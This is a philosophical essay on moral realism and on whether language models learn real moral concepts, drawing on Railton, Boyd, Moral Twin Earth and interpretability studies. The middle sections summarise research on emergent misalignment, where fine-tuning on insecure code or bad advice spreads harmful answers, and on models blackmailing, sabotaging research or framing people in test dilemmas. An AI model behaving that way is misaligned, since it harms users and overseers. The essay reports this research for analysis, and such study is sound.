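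Railton finds some support in history. Moral concern has spread from the tribe to larger groups and, at least in theory, to all of humanity. People now justify moral rules less by divine command or codes of honour and more by their effects on human interests. Norms against theft and aggression, which protect nearly everyone, also became established more easily than norms against slavery or caste, which a powerful group had reason to resist. Railton calls his own account sketchy and one-sided, and he does not claim steady progress, since plantation slavery in the New World arose late and lasted for centuries.

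These qualifications make the theory hard to refute, because repression or poor organisation could explain why any given injustice produced no unrest. A fair test would require measuring how far a society discounts a group's interests independently of how much the group protests, and specifying in advance when unrest should appear. The theory would gain support if, among societies with similar repression and similar opportunities to organise, greater neglect led to more unrest even where people had at first thought their treatment fair. It would lose support if beliefs about fairness predicted unrest equally well on their own. Railton notes that long-suffering groups often rebel only when someone threatens their customary rights, which suggests that a sudden loss may matter more than the level of injustice.

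Power is another possible explanation, since norms may simply reflect which groups can win concessions by striking or rebelling. We should be able to tell the two explanations apart by looking at the treatment of those who cannot organise, such as children and future generations. Railton suggests that other people identify with them and act on their behalf. If such groups made gains only when this suited the powerful, power would be the better explanation. His historical evidence also could not distinguish his definition of rightness from similar ones, such as one that gives more weight to how evenly a society distributes benefits.

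### The authority of morality

A tyrant with a loyal army could accept everything Railton says, agree that the regime is unjust, and see no reason to change it. Many philosophers think a theory that allows this leaves out morality's authority. On their view, if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. J. L. Mackie agreed that objective values would need this kind of authority, but he thought it would make them "utterly different from anything else in the universe" (quoted in Oliveira and Perrine), and he concluded that no objective values exist.

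Railton accepts that the tyrant may have no reason to be just. Railton discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it pays. The knave understands the concept of justice and uses it in his calculations, because he needs to know which people and institutions are just and which only seem so. He doesn't care about justice, though. Railton thinks moral requirements still apply to the knave, just as the rules of logic apply to someone who has contradictory beliefs about a forgotten acquaintance but may have no practical reason to look for the mistake.

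Boyd likewise allows that a nonhuman reasoner could understand goodness and be indifferent to it. A neural network could therefore have an accurate concept of Boyd's cluster without any tendency to promote it. He thinks people are different because they rely on sympathy both to see how others are faring and to care about it. On his view, someone who lacks sympathy will usually judge badly as well as act badly, though con artists may be exceptions.

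The objection casts doubt on whether the properties that Boyd and Railton describe are *moral* properties, not on whether they exist. Whether they are moral depends on whether authority over everyone is part of what "wrong" means, and predicting unrest better would not settle that question.

### Is explanation the right test?

Some realists think that Harman asked the wrong question. David Enoch, who believes in moral truths that are not natural facts, grants for the sake of argument that they explain nothing we observe, but argues that we need them to deliberate. Someone deciding whether to report a friend's crime is trying to find out what they ought to do, which makes sense only if there is an answer to find. People cannot stop deliberating, any more than they can stop trying to explain things. Enoch concludes that if we may believe in electrons because we need them to explain things,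 we may also believe in these moral truths because we need them to deliberate.

The parallel is imperfect. The success of theories about electrons would be surprising if there were no electrons, but people could deliberate just as they do now if there were no truths about what we ought to do, as long as they believed there were. Enoch can reply that inference to the best explanation also needs a justification, and that the best one available may be that we can't do without it.

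Ronald Dworkin rejected the demand that moral properties play a causal role. He mocked the idea of moral particles, which he called "morons", acting on our minds as protons act on a cloud chamber. In his view, the reasons for thinking slavery wrong are moral reasons, such as what it does to the people enslaved, and they are no weaker if wrongness causes nothing. This view protects moral beliefs from Harman's challenge, but it also means successful predictions of events could not confirm them.

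Brogaard and Slote show that a naturalist can take a similar position. They hold that an act is wrong when it shows that the agent lacks empathy. Lacking empathy is a natural property, and we can learn by observation what somebody did and why. But they think we know by reflection that such acts are wrong, without testing the claim against experience.

### If prediction did require moral concepts

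*Beliefs* about right and wrong are useful for prediction. Knowing what jurors consider wrong, for example, helps predict their verdict, and Harman would agree. It would be more interesting if a policy's injustice improved predictions even after the forecaster accounted for what everybody believed about it, and if no equally simple non-moral concept did as well.

Harman's contrast between ethics and science would then fail. We would have the same kind of evidence for injustice as for valence, and good reason to think that the concept tracks a regularity in the world. If injustice also had many effects that recurred in different societies, it could qualify as a natural kind on Khalidi's account. It would depend on minds, since only creatures with minds have the relevant interests. But like a recession, it could exist even if nobody believed that it did.

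This would be a victory for the kind of moral realism that Boyd and Railton defend. But it would not show that everyone has a reason to avoid injustice. Nor would it refute someone who accepts that the concept picks out a real feature of societies but thinks that calling that feature "unjust" expresses disapproval. It might not even favour naturalism, because Majors (2007) argues in *Moral explanation* that realists who think moral properties are not natural should also be open to their having a causal role.

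If moral concepts turned out to be dispensable, that would weaken Sturgeon's argument the most. Railton could say that the non-moral concept that replaced "unjust" picks out the same property, just as a physicist's description of an atom can account for its valence. Enoch's and Dworkin's arguments would be unaffected, because they don't rest on prediction.

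## How well do networks' moral concepts compress, generalise and recur?

People constantly write about right and wrong, so a language model that predicts their writing has to learn something about moral words. Researchers have begun to check whether the resulting concepts compress the data, extend to new cases and turn up in different learners, the three signs that usually count in a concept's favour.

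### One moral concept or several?

If people's moral judgements all depend on one property, a single direction in a model's activity might summarise them. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for such a direction in OLMo, a family of openly available language models. The study used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic.

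The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six moral directions was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the layer. At 0.26, two directions are about 75 degrees apart. If six directions all have the same cosine *c* with one another, the best single direction accounts for

(1 + 5*c*) / 6

of their total variation. That is 17% for unrelated directions, 100% for identical ones and 38% when *c* is 0.26. One general moral direction is therefore a poor substitute for the six, although they do have something in common.

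The average cosine between six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and grammaticality, was only 0.013, so the method does not produce a common part for every set of concepts. But moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the common part is moral or merely emotional. The non-moral set could not settle this because sentiment was its only emotional concept, so there was no way to test whether emotional concepts also have a common part.

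Moral dilemmas were even harder to summarise. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller to spare them hours of agony, which sets care against authority. The directions for the two concerns in a dilemma accounted for about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for two concerns that were not involved. The true figure may be higher, because 16 pairs of sentences give only a noisy estimate of a direction.

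A concept can also be too broad. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of the act and the quality of the grammar varied independently. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.8, and that of a flawless sentence about paying for clean water projects at 9.3.

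Although morality distorted both models' grammar ratings, their moral ratings hardly depended on grammar and had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. When Cho and colleagues removed the moral direction from Qwen's activity, its grammar ratings came closer to people's. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept morality and grammar about as separate as people did. A single concept of "good" may be a compact summary for a weak model, but moral and grammatical goodness vary independently in what people write, so a better predictor has to separate them.

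### The same moral categories in many models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found directions for five of the moral foundations in 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They derived the directions from short moral scenarios and then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The models distinguished the foundations in ways that matched these labels. Adding a direction to a model's activity also shifted its moral answers predictably, so the directions can influence those answers, not just correlate with them.

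These concepts appear before companies train their models to behave well. Yu and colleagues found them in models that had only learned to predict text. In the OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson found that the part the moral directions share had formed within the first 5,000 training steps.

However, the models all learned from human writing, which alone could explain the agreement. The researchers also chose the categories in advance, so a probe for loyalty shows that a model can pick out what psychologists call loyalty, but not that the model would have divided morality that way on its own. The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, though with six directions the test was too weak to rule out the grouping. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different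 groups.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots to write code with security flaws. The chatbots then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and did not find it in models they fine-tuned on secure code. Other researchers later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

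Some people see this as evidence that models have one general concept of good and bad. Insecure code and bad medical advice have little in common except that they are bad for the person who asked. If a model already has a direction for badness, training can fit all the examples by shifting its activity along that direction. Learning to be bad only when writing code would require an extra condition. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than the narrow one.

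Soligo and colleagues also compared models they had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. The directions associated with misbehaviour were very similar across these models, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three places where activity from one fine-tuned model could partly replace activity from another.

Another explanation is that the training brings out a malicious character. Fiction and online arguments contain many malicious people, and someone who would sabotage your code would probably also give you bad advice. A model could learn from descriptions of such people that these behaviours go together, without having a general concept of badness.

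Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from bad training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and therefore measures emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

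### How far does it spread?

A general switch from good to bad should affect a model's answers to all sorts of questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's representation lay from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

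After harmful training, models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. The correlation for individual prompts would probably be weaker, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result.

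A gradual decline is compatible with a general concept, since training could affect that concept most strongly in familiar settings. Two other results are harder to reconcile with a single direction:

- **Format.** Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.
- **Transfer.** In one OLMo model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

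The high similarity that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore depend on their datasets all consisting of advice. Li and colleagues also argue against the idea of an evil character, because models they simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent decline with distance. This evidence is weaker, since the correlation for those models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

An apparent recovery from misalignment can also depend on a superficial feature. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, and it stayed well behaved during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round caused misalignment again. The model may have learned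 something about long answers that looked like lasting moral improvement.

The evidence therefore supports the view that these models have a concept of badness that covers more than the training task but far from everything bad. It also suggests that the concept is partly tied to the kind of text it appears in.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to improve its Claude models' behaviour in fictional dilemmas where a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and adding more data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

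They got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, which took 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. The advice conversations also produced the best behaviour in a broader audit, even though the model had not been the one in the dilemma during training, so what it learned was not specific to one kind of situation.

The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The training therefore spread one company's account of good conduct, and its success does not show that the account is correct.

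In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described different sets of values, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still learn different values. As with "green" and "grue", the examples fitted more than one generalisation, and the earlier documents helped determine which one a model learned. If every capable model already had the same concept of good, the documents should have made less difference.

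Good behaviour does not always generalise to new contexts, either. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the May results, which came from the most successful of several methods. It may also be that a model can recognise good behaviour in a new context without behaving well there.

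### Must right actions have something in common?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral concepts must follow a pattern. They disagree with philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who think that no set of principles determines which actions are right. Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, fun is usually a reason to do something, but cruelty is worse when the cruel person enjoys it.

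Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from the fact that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They argue that if right actions had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the examples wouldn't help people judge new cases. Since people do manage to judge them, right actions must share a pattern. The pattern may be too complicated to write down as a rule, but people can still recognise it, just as most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

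The argument applies to neural networks, which also learn from limited data. Cho and colleagues wrote their sentences for the study, and the models' moral ratings of them still closely matched people's. The models could not have done this unless there were some regularity in how people use moral words.

The usual reply is that the pattern may lie in human responses. Puns, pratfalls and awkward silences can all be funny, and perhaps all they have in common is that they amuse people. A learner with no sense of humour could still predict laughter by learning about audiences. John McDowell argued in 1981 that moral concepts may likewise group actions in ways that make sense only to someone who shares the concerns behind them. An outsider who saw only the actions might find no pattern.

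This reply accepts that there is a pattern but places it in people's reactions to actions rather than in the actions themselves. Wrongness would then depend on minds, as money does, but still be real. Language models cannot easily show which view is right, because they learn about actions and people's reactions from the same texts. One could train a model only on old texts and test it on moral questions on which people have since changed their minds. If it predicted the old verdicts, it would have learned the responses of that time, but if it predicted the new ones, some deeper pattern in the old texts must have pointed towards them.

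### A natural abstraction of good?

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, and Gabriel Alfour debate whether recent models have found a natural abstraction of good, a concept that capable learners would tend to arrive at whatever their starting point. Davidad thinks leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and learned such a concept at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour thinks neither people nor models have discovered one. He argues that human morals work tolerably well close to ordinary experience and fail badly outside it.

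Models still deceive their users, as davidad admits. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam, and who makes different mistakes from a student who has only memorised methods and is more likely to improve with practice. He also regards emergent misalignment as evidence for his view, because it shows that models can extend moral concepts from narrow examples to new contexts. The later findings on distance and format weaken this evidence.

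Most of his confidence comes from long conversations with models. He thinks question-and-answer tests cannot detect the concept, but that someone with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that someone who spends most of their time with one source of opinions comes to find its answers natural, whether or not they are true. Alfour would give more weight to a record of how models acted in many real moral situations, or to agreement from people both sides recognise as exceptionally moral.

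Alfour also said that if good were a natural concept, he would expect people to reliably solve coordination problems, know how to raise children well and settle some lasting disputes, such as those over abortion and euthanasia. He would also expect an agreed way to break morality into parts, as there is an agreed definition of an integral. davidad replied that mathematicians could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined the integral, so the lack of a definition proves little. He predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

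The two of them can check that prediction, but agreement by 2032 would be ambiguous if people had reached it by consulting the same few models. Alfour anticipated this and asked that the solutions not become common knowledge through mass delusion about AI.

In his fuller account, an interview with Vals titled *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad holds that good does not depend on human minds, but that a model has to start from human writing to have much chance of finding it. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which became superb at board games by playing against itself but learned nothing about values. This raises a further difficulty, because the most convincing evidence that good is independent of human culture would come from a learner with no access to that culture, and he expects such a learner to fail.

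### Morality, human judgement or local custom

Alfour remarked that a model can more easily understand our understanding of good than good itself. Nearly all the measurements above fail to show which of the two a model has learned, because they compare models with human verdicts or with a standard that people wrote. The people who rated the sentences for Cho and colleagues were all native English speakers. A model could match their ratings by tracking what is right, what people in general tend to judge right, or what is customary among English speakers. Any of the three would lead it to rate selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients as wrong.

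Custom is the easiest of the three to test for, because customs differ. One reader of the *Dialogue* reported that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave more moralising answers about drug use when the question was in Russian. If that is typical, part of what looks like a concept of good is a record of what speakers of each language say. Researchers could measure how much of a model's moral judgement stays the same when they change the language, period or culture of its training texts.

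Whatever stayed the same might still be human judgement rather than morality. Separating the two would require cases where nearly everyone is mistaken. A model that had learned to predict people would repeat the mistake in those cases. A model that disagreed with everyone would score worse on every test described here, even if it was right.

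## Which property would a learned moral concept refer to?

People can all be mistaken about what is wrong only if "wrong" refers to something other than whatever people call wrong. "Water" works this way. In 1750 nobody knew that water is H₂O, but anyone who had used the word for XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, would have been mistaken. If moral words work the same way, a network trained on human writing could learn a concept of a property that none of the writers could define.

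### From "water" to "good"

Kripke and Putnam explained reference by causes instead of definitions. As Brogaard and Slote describe the theory, a speaker first attaches a word to something, for example by pointing to a new puppy and naming it Foxtrot. Other people pick up the name, intending to refer to whatever the previous speaker referred to, and the chain can continue for centuries. The words that start the chain don't have to be accurate. If you point out "the man drinking Scotch" at a party, your colleague may know whom you mean even if the man is drinking ginger ale.

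A word for a substance also has to apply beyond the first sample. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, quotes Putnam's explanation. Someone who points to a glass of liquid and calls it water assumes it is the same liquid as most of what people around them call water. Chemists can later find out what makes it the same liquid.

Moral naturalists use this theory to answer G. E. Moore's best-known argument. Moore pointed out that people can sensibly doubt that pleasure is good but not that pleasure is pleasure, and concluded that "good" and "pleasure" stand for different things. But people could once sensibly doubt that Hesperus, the evening star, was Phosphorus, the morning star, even though both names refer to Venus. So such doubt does not show that "good" refers to something other than a natural property.

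Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote the version of the theory of reference that Boyd extended to moral words. Roughly, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include deference to experts, the transmission of roughly true beliefs, and fairly accurate ways of recognising easy cases. Suppose that experience of famine, friendship and tyranny gradually corrects people's opinions about what is good, until most of them are true of Boyd's cluster of human goods. On this theory, "good" then refers to that cluster, even if nobody has defined it.

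### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's story to argue that moral words do not work like "water". Their argument has five steps:

1. Grant that a single natural property regulates how people on Earth use "right", in Boyd's sense. Suppose it is a consequentialist property, so that an act is right if it has the best consequences.
2. Imagine Moral Twin Earth, where people also use a word "right" to evaluate actions and decide what to do. A different property regulates their usage. It is deontological, meaning that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they would have the best consequences.
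3. According to the causal theory, the two words refer to different properties. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. An Earthling who calls pushing him "right" and a Twin Earthling who calls it "not right" could both be speaking the truth.
4. But if the two met, they would seem to disagree. They would translate each other's word as "right" and argue about the man on the bridge. Travellers who found XYZ on Putnam's Twin Earth would have nothing left to argue about once they had analysed the liquid.
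5. The causal theory therefore gives the wrong account of moral words.

The 1996 paper replaces the twin planet with Martians and adds that each side would keep its own moral theory even after ideal reflection. Horgan and Timmons call the causal theory chauvinistic because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of that group's words.

They think something similar happens on Earth. Putnam once described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who considered all government spending on welfare, including public schools, morally impermissible. If further reflection would never have led the two to agree, and different properties regulated their use of "impermissible", the theory implies that they meant different things by it. This example is weaker than the imaginary one because Putnam and Nozick learned the word from the same community. Boyd's mechanisms include deference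 to other speakers, so one philosopher's unusual opinions need not change what the word refers to.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable, because it contains an epistemic constraint on reference. For Boyd, a property that causes people to use a word is its referent only if their beliefs also tend to become true of it. So Horgan and Timmons cannot show that the two communities refer to different properties just by supposing that different things cause their judgements. But they can also suppose that each community's beliefs would go on becoming truer of a different property. Boyd's definition then seems to give the words different referents, and the apparent disagreement still needs an explanation.

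### Does the intuition count as evidence?

Dowell accepts, for the sake of argument, that most people would describe the communities as disagreeing, but denies that this is evidence about meaning. In Putnam's story, English speakers judge that their own word "water" doesn't apply to XYZ. In the Moral Twin Earth case, they have to judge whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of theirs, and being able to speak English doesn't enable them to do that.

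Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school and has learned many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may know water only by its taste and feel, from bathtubs and sippy cups. That is enough to ask for water, though it wouldn't help the child decide which foreign words mean "water". Children also learn "right" and "wrong" early, and Dowell finds it implausible that they need a field linguist's skills to do so.

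Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning shows how reference could depend on facts that speakers don't know. Beavers slap the water with their tails to signal danger. Most slaps are false alarms, but they still mean danger, because taking cover helps the other beavers only when the danger is real. Similarly, what a word refers to depends on what has made it worth using in the past. If different properties have made "right" worth using on the two planets, the inhabitants are talking about different things, however strongly they feel that they disagree.

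Dowell's reply removes an objection to the causal theory but gives no reason to accept the theory. It also weakens one argument for some other theories, namely that they can explain the apparent disagreement.

Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, presents a case that involves no foreign language. You are recovering from a spaceship crash, and nobody knows which planet you came from. It seems wrong to you to push the man off the bridge. A nurse tells you that, according to the forensics team, you come from C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, so the crash must have impaired your moral judgement. Sinhababu asks whether this settles the question in favour of pushing him. Most people would find it odd to decide a moral question by finding out where a spaceship came from. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* similarly sets the objection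 within a single mind and applies it to causal theories of thought as well as language.

A causal theorist can reply that someone with amnesia might also need a forensics team to learn whether their word "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ. That is true, and a thirsty person could drink either liquid without knowing which it is. But the person from C-Earth has to decide whether to push someone to his death, and seems to need a reason to follow their home planet's concept.

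Other philosophers accept that the communities talk about different properties, but suggest that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings might still disagree about what to do. If one person says "let's push him" and another says "let's not", they are in conflict even though neither has made a statement that could be false. This explains why the communities would argue, but a realist who accepts it can no longer say that the facts about what is right would settle the argument.

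### Could naturalness pick out one property?

Past uses of "green" fit grue just as well, so usage alone does not explain why the word refers to green. David Lewis proposed that a word tends to refer to the most natural property that fits its usage reasonably well, an idea known as reference magnetism. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied similar ideas to moral words. If one property is much more natural than its rivals, "right" could refer to it on both planets despite the differences in usage. The two communities would then really disagree, and at least one of them would have many false moral beliefs.

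This saves the disagreement only if there is such a property. Neither "has the best consequences" nor "respects everyone's rights" would rank high on Lewis's scale, since a definition of either in terms of fundamental physics would be enormously long. A defender could use some other standard. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) proposes that moral terms work much like natural kind terms but don't pick out natural kinds. If the relevant kinds are the ones that matter to ethics, as the relevant kinds for "water" are chemical, both communities could be referring to the same property, but identifying it would require doing some ethics first.

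Appealing to naturalness might also give the wrong property. Suppose the most natural property near the two communities' usage was "increases the number of living people". If naturalness counted for enough, "right" would refer to that property, and both communities would be badly wrong about morality. Most people would sooner conclude that the theory of reference was wrong. To rule this out, a defender of this view has to say how much misuse of a word naturalness can override, and why a more natural property should have more authority over what people do.

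### Could practical role pick out one property?

Earthlings and Twin Earthlings do at least use the word "right" for the same purpose. Someone on either planet who concludes that an act is right, all things considered, normally stops deliberating and does it. Ralph Wedgwood and others have proposed that a moral word's role in practical reasoning determines what it refers to. *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2021) discusses a general version of this proposal, which Matti Eklund calls referential normativity. It holds that if two words conventionally have the same normative role, they refer to the same property. On this view, even humans and intelligent spiders could disagree about what is right if their words had the same role, because they would be talking about the same property.

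Eklund argues that realists who believe that reality itself favours certain ways of acting have little choice but to accept this. If the two communities refer to different properties, these realists will want to know which community's word picks out what reality favours. But an Earthling who asks "Which acts are *really* right?" is asking only about the property that "right" picks out on Earth. A Twin Earthling has the same difficulty, so neither seems able to ask the realist's question. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, describes a similar problem for one person, who knows that they ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, incompatible thing, where "ought*" expresses an alternative to our concept.

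Schroeter and Schroeter object that a moral concept's practical role contains too little information to determine which property the concept refers to. The role consists of motives, emotions and decisions, but the property has to separate right acts from all others in every possible situation. A concept used to end deliberation, for example, could equally well refer to having the best consequences or to respecting everyone's rights. A word with that role might even refer to nothing and simply express a decision.

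They also argue that what we take someone's words to mean should help explain how that person thinks. Their example is Theresa May, whose decisions as prime minister would make no sense to anyone who took her word "Brexit" to refer to the number three. This requirement is hard to meet on Moral Twin Earth if "right" there refers to having the best consequences, because its inhabitants would then constantly make judgements about consequences while paying attention to rights. Their reasoning would be easier to explain if they were thinking about rights.

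A defender can supply the missing information with a moral premise. If a word's role is to lead people to blame one another, for instance, it might refer to whatever *deserves* blame. Both communities' words would then have the same referent, provided there is a fact about who deserves blame. But nobody could work out that referent from the role and the usage alone. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies to Eklund that fixing reference by inferential role does not help secure the ambitious kind of realism, and that defenders of this realism can answer the challenge in another way.

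### Two networks and the man on the bridge

Suppose engineers train one network on the writings of Earth and another, of the same design, on the writings of Moral Twin Earth. Researchers find a direction for "good" in each network, and altering the activity along it changes the moral verdicts the network outputs. For simplicity, suppose Earthlings call an act good if it saves more lives than it takes. Twin Earthlings also require that the act not involve deliberately killing anyone.

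| Act | Lives saved minus lives lost | Deliberately kills someone? | Earth network | Twin network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a child out of a river | +1 | No | Good | Good |
| Poisoning a rival | −1 | Yes | Not good | Not good |
| Rescuing five people instead of one | +4 | No | Good | Good |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | +4 | Yes | Good | Not good |

The researchers then test the networks on 1,000 new cases, 20 of which resemble the bridge. Each network predicts its own community's verdicts perfectly and would correctly predict 98% of the other community's. The theories differ over what the two concepts refer to.

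| Theory | What the two concepts refer to | Which network is right about the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal regulation | Different properties, one for each community | Both |
| Naturalness | One property, if it is natural enough to outweigh the differences in usage | At most one |
| Practical role | One property, if both concepts guide action in the same way | At most one |

The causal theory is harder to apply to the networks than to the communities. Suppose Earthlings wrongly believe that a certain drug saves lives, and so they call prescribing it good. Training will reward the Earth network for calling it good too. The network's concept therefore tends to become true of what Earthlings *call* good, not of what saves lives. Someone could reply that the network borrows its reference from the writers, as a person who can't tell elms from beeches borrows the reference of "elm" from botanists.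 But people borrow reference by intending to use a word as others do, and whether a network can intend anything is disputed.

One way to measure a property's naturalness is by the length of its description. "Saves more lives than it costs" is the shorter definition, but it has 20 exceptions in 1,000 cases when applied to the Twin Earthlings' verdicts. Recording those exceptions takes about 141 bits, by the same arithmetic as the flipped cells in a striped image. Adding "without deliberately killing anyone" might take 30 bits and would remove them all. The shortest description of the Twin Earthlings' usage therefore mentions killing, and gives the same referent as the causal theory. If only one case in 1,000 resembled the bridge, the exceptions would take about 11 bits, and leaving out the added clause would give the shorter description. What Twin Earthlings meant by "good" would then depend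 on how often they discussed killing one person to save several. A defender of naturalness can avoid this by using a standard other than description length, but the networks' data would not provide one.

A network that only predicts text does not use its concept of good to decide anything, so under the practical-role theory the concept may have no referent. Suppose engineers add a program that carries out whichever available act scores highest along the network's "good" direction. The concept now has a practical role, so according to the theory it may refer to what is really good. The direction and the network's predictions about what people will write have not changed, so predictive accuracy could not reveal any change in reference.

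Accuracy on these cases also couldn't show which theory is correct, because all three are compatible with both networks correctly predicting what their communities will write. Researchers could find out which property regulates a community's usage by varying whether an act kills someone while keeping the number of lives the same. A causal theorist would say that the word refers to that property, but someone who thinks reference depends on naturalness or practical role could accept the result and deny that it settles the referent. A network trained on conversations between the two planets might correctly predict that their inhabitants would argue about the bridge. Horgan and Timmons would expect that, and Dowell would say that people can argue without realising that they mean different things.

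Predicting how moral opinions change could be more informative. Horgan and Timmons simply suppose that the communities would never converge. Researchers could train networks on each community's writings from successive centuries and see whether the verdicts about the bridge move closer together as people learn more facts. If they did, and the communities had not copied each other, a single property might be correcting both communities' opinions, and under Boyd's theory "good" could refer to that property on both planets. If the verdicts stayed apart, the causal theorist would have to accept that the communities were talking about different things.

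Someone would still have to choose which concept to act on. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is right in the Twin Earthlings' sense. The visitor has no false beliefs but still has to decide which kind of knowledge to consult. Engineers who could connect either network's "good" direction to a machine that controls the trolley would face the same decision, even if they knew exactly what each direction referred to.

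## Does the way a concept was selected undercut trust in it?

Engineers who knew exactly what a network's "good" direction referred to might still distrust it because of how training produced it. A debunking argument tries to justify this kind of distrust by showing that we can explain where a belief or concept came from without assuming that it is true. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman finds such arguments in disputes about colour, free will, mathematics, religion, natural kinds and many other topics. The best-known examples concern morality and begin with natural selection.

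### Joyce and Street on natural selection

Richard Joyce thinks that human beings evolved a conscience in two stages, according to the lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022). First came a tendency to help relatives. Natural selection favours helping when

*rB* > *C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so a sacrifice that costs the helper one child but gives a sibling three is favourable, since 1.5 is more than 1. Later came a tendency to help people who would return the favour, along with hostility to cheats. A mere desire to help would have been unreliable, because people who are tired or distracted don't always do what they want to do. Joyce suggests that natural selection therefore disposed us to believe that we *must* help, whether we want to or not.

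His argument then has five steps:

1. We evolved to make moral judgements because they helped our ancestors to reproduce.
2. The judgements would have helped even if they were not true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they were not true.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So they are unjustified.

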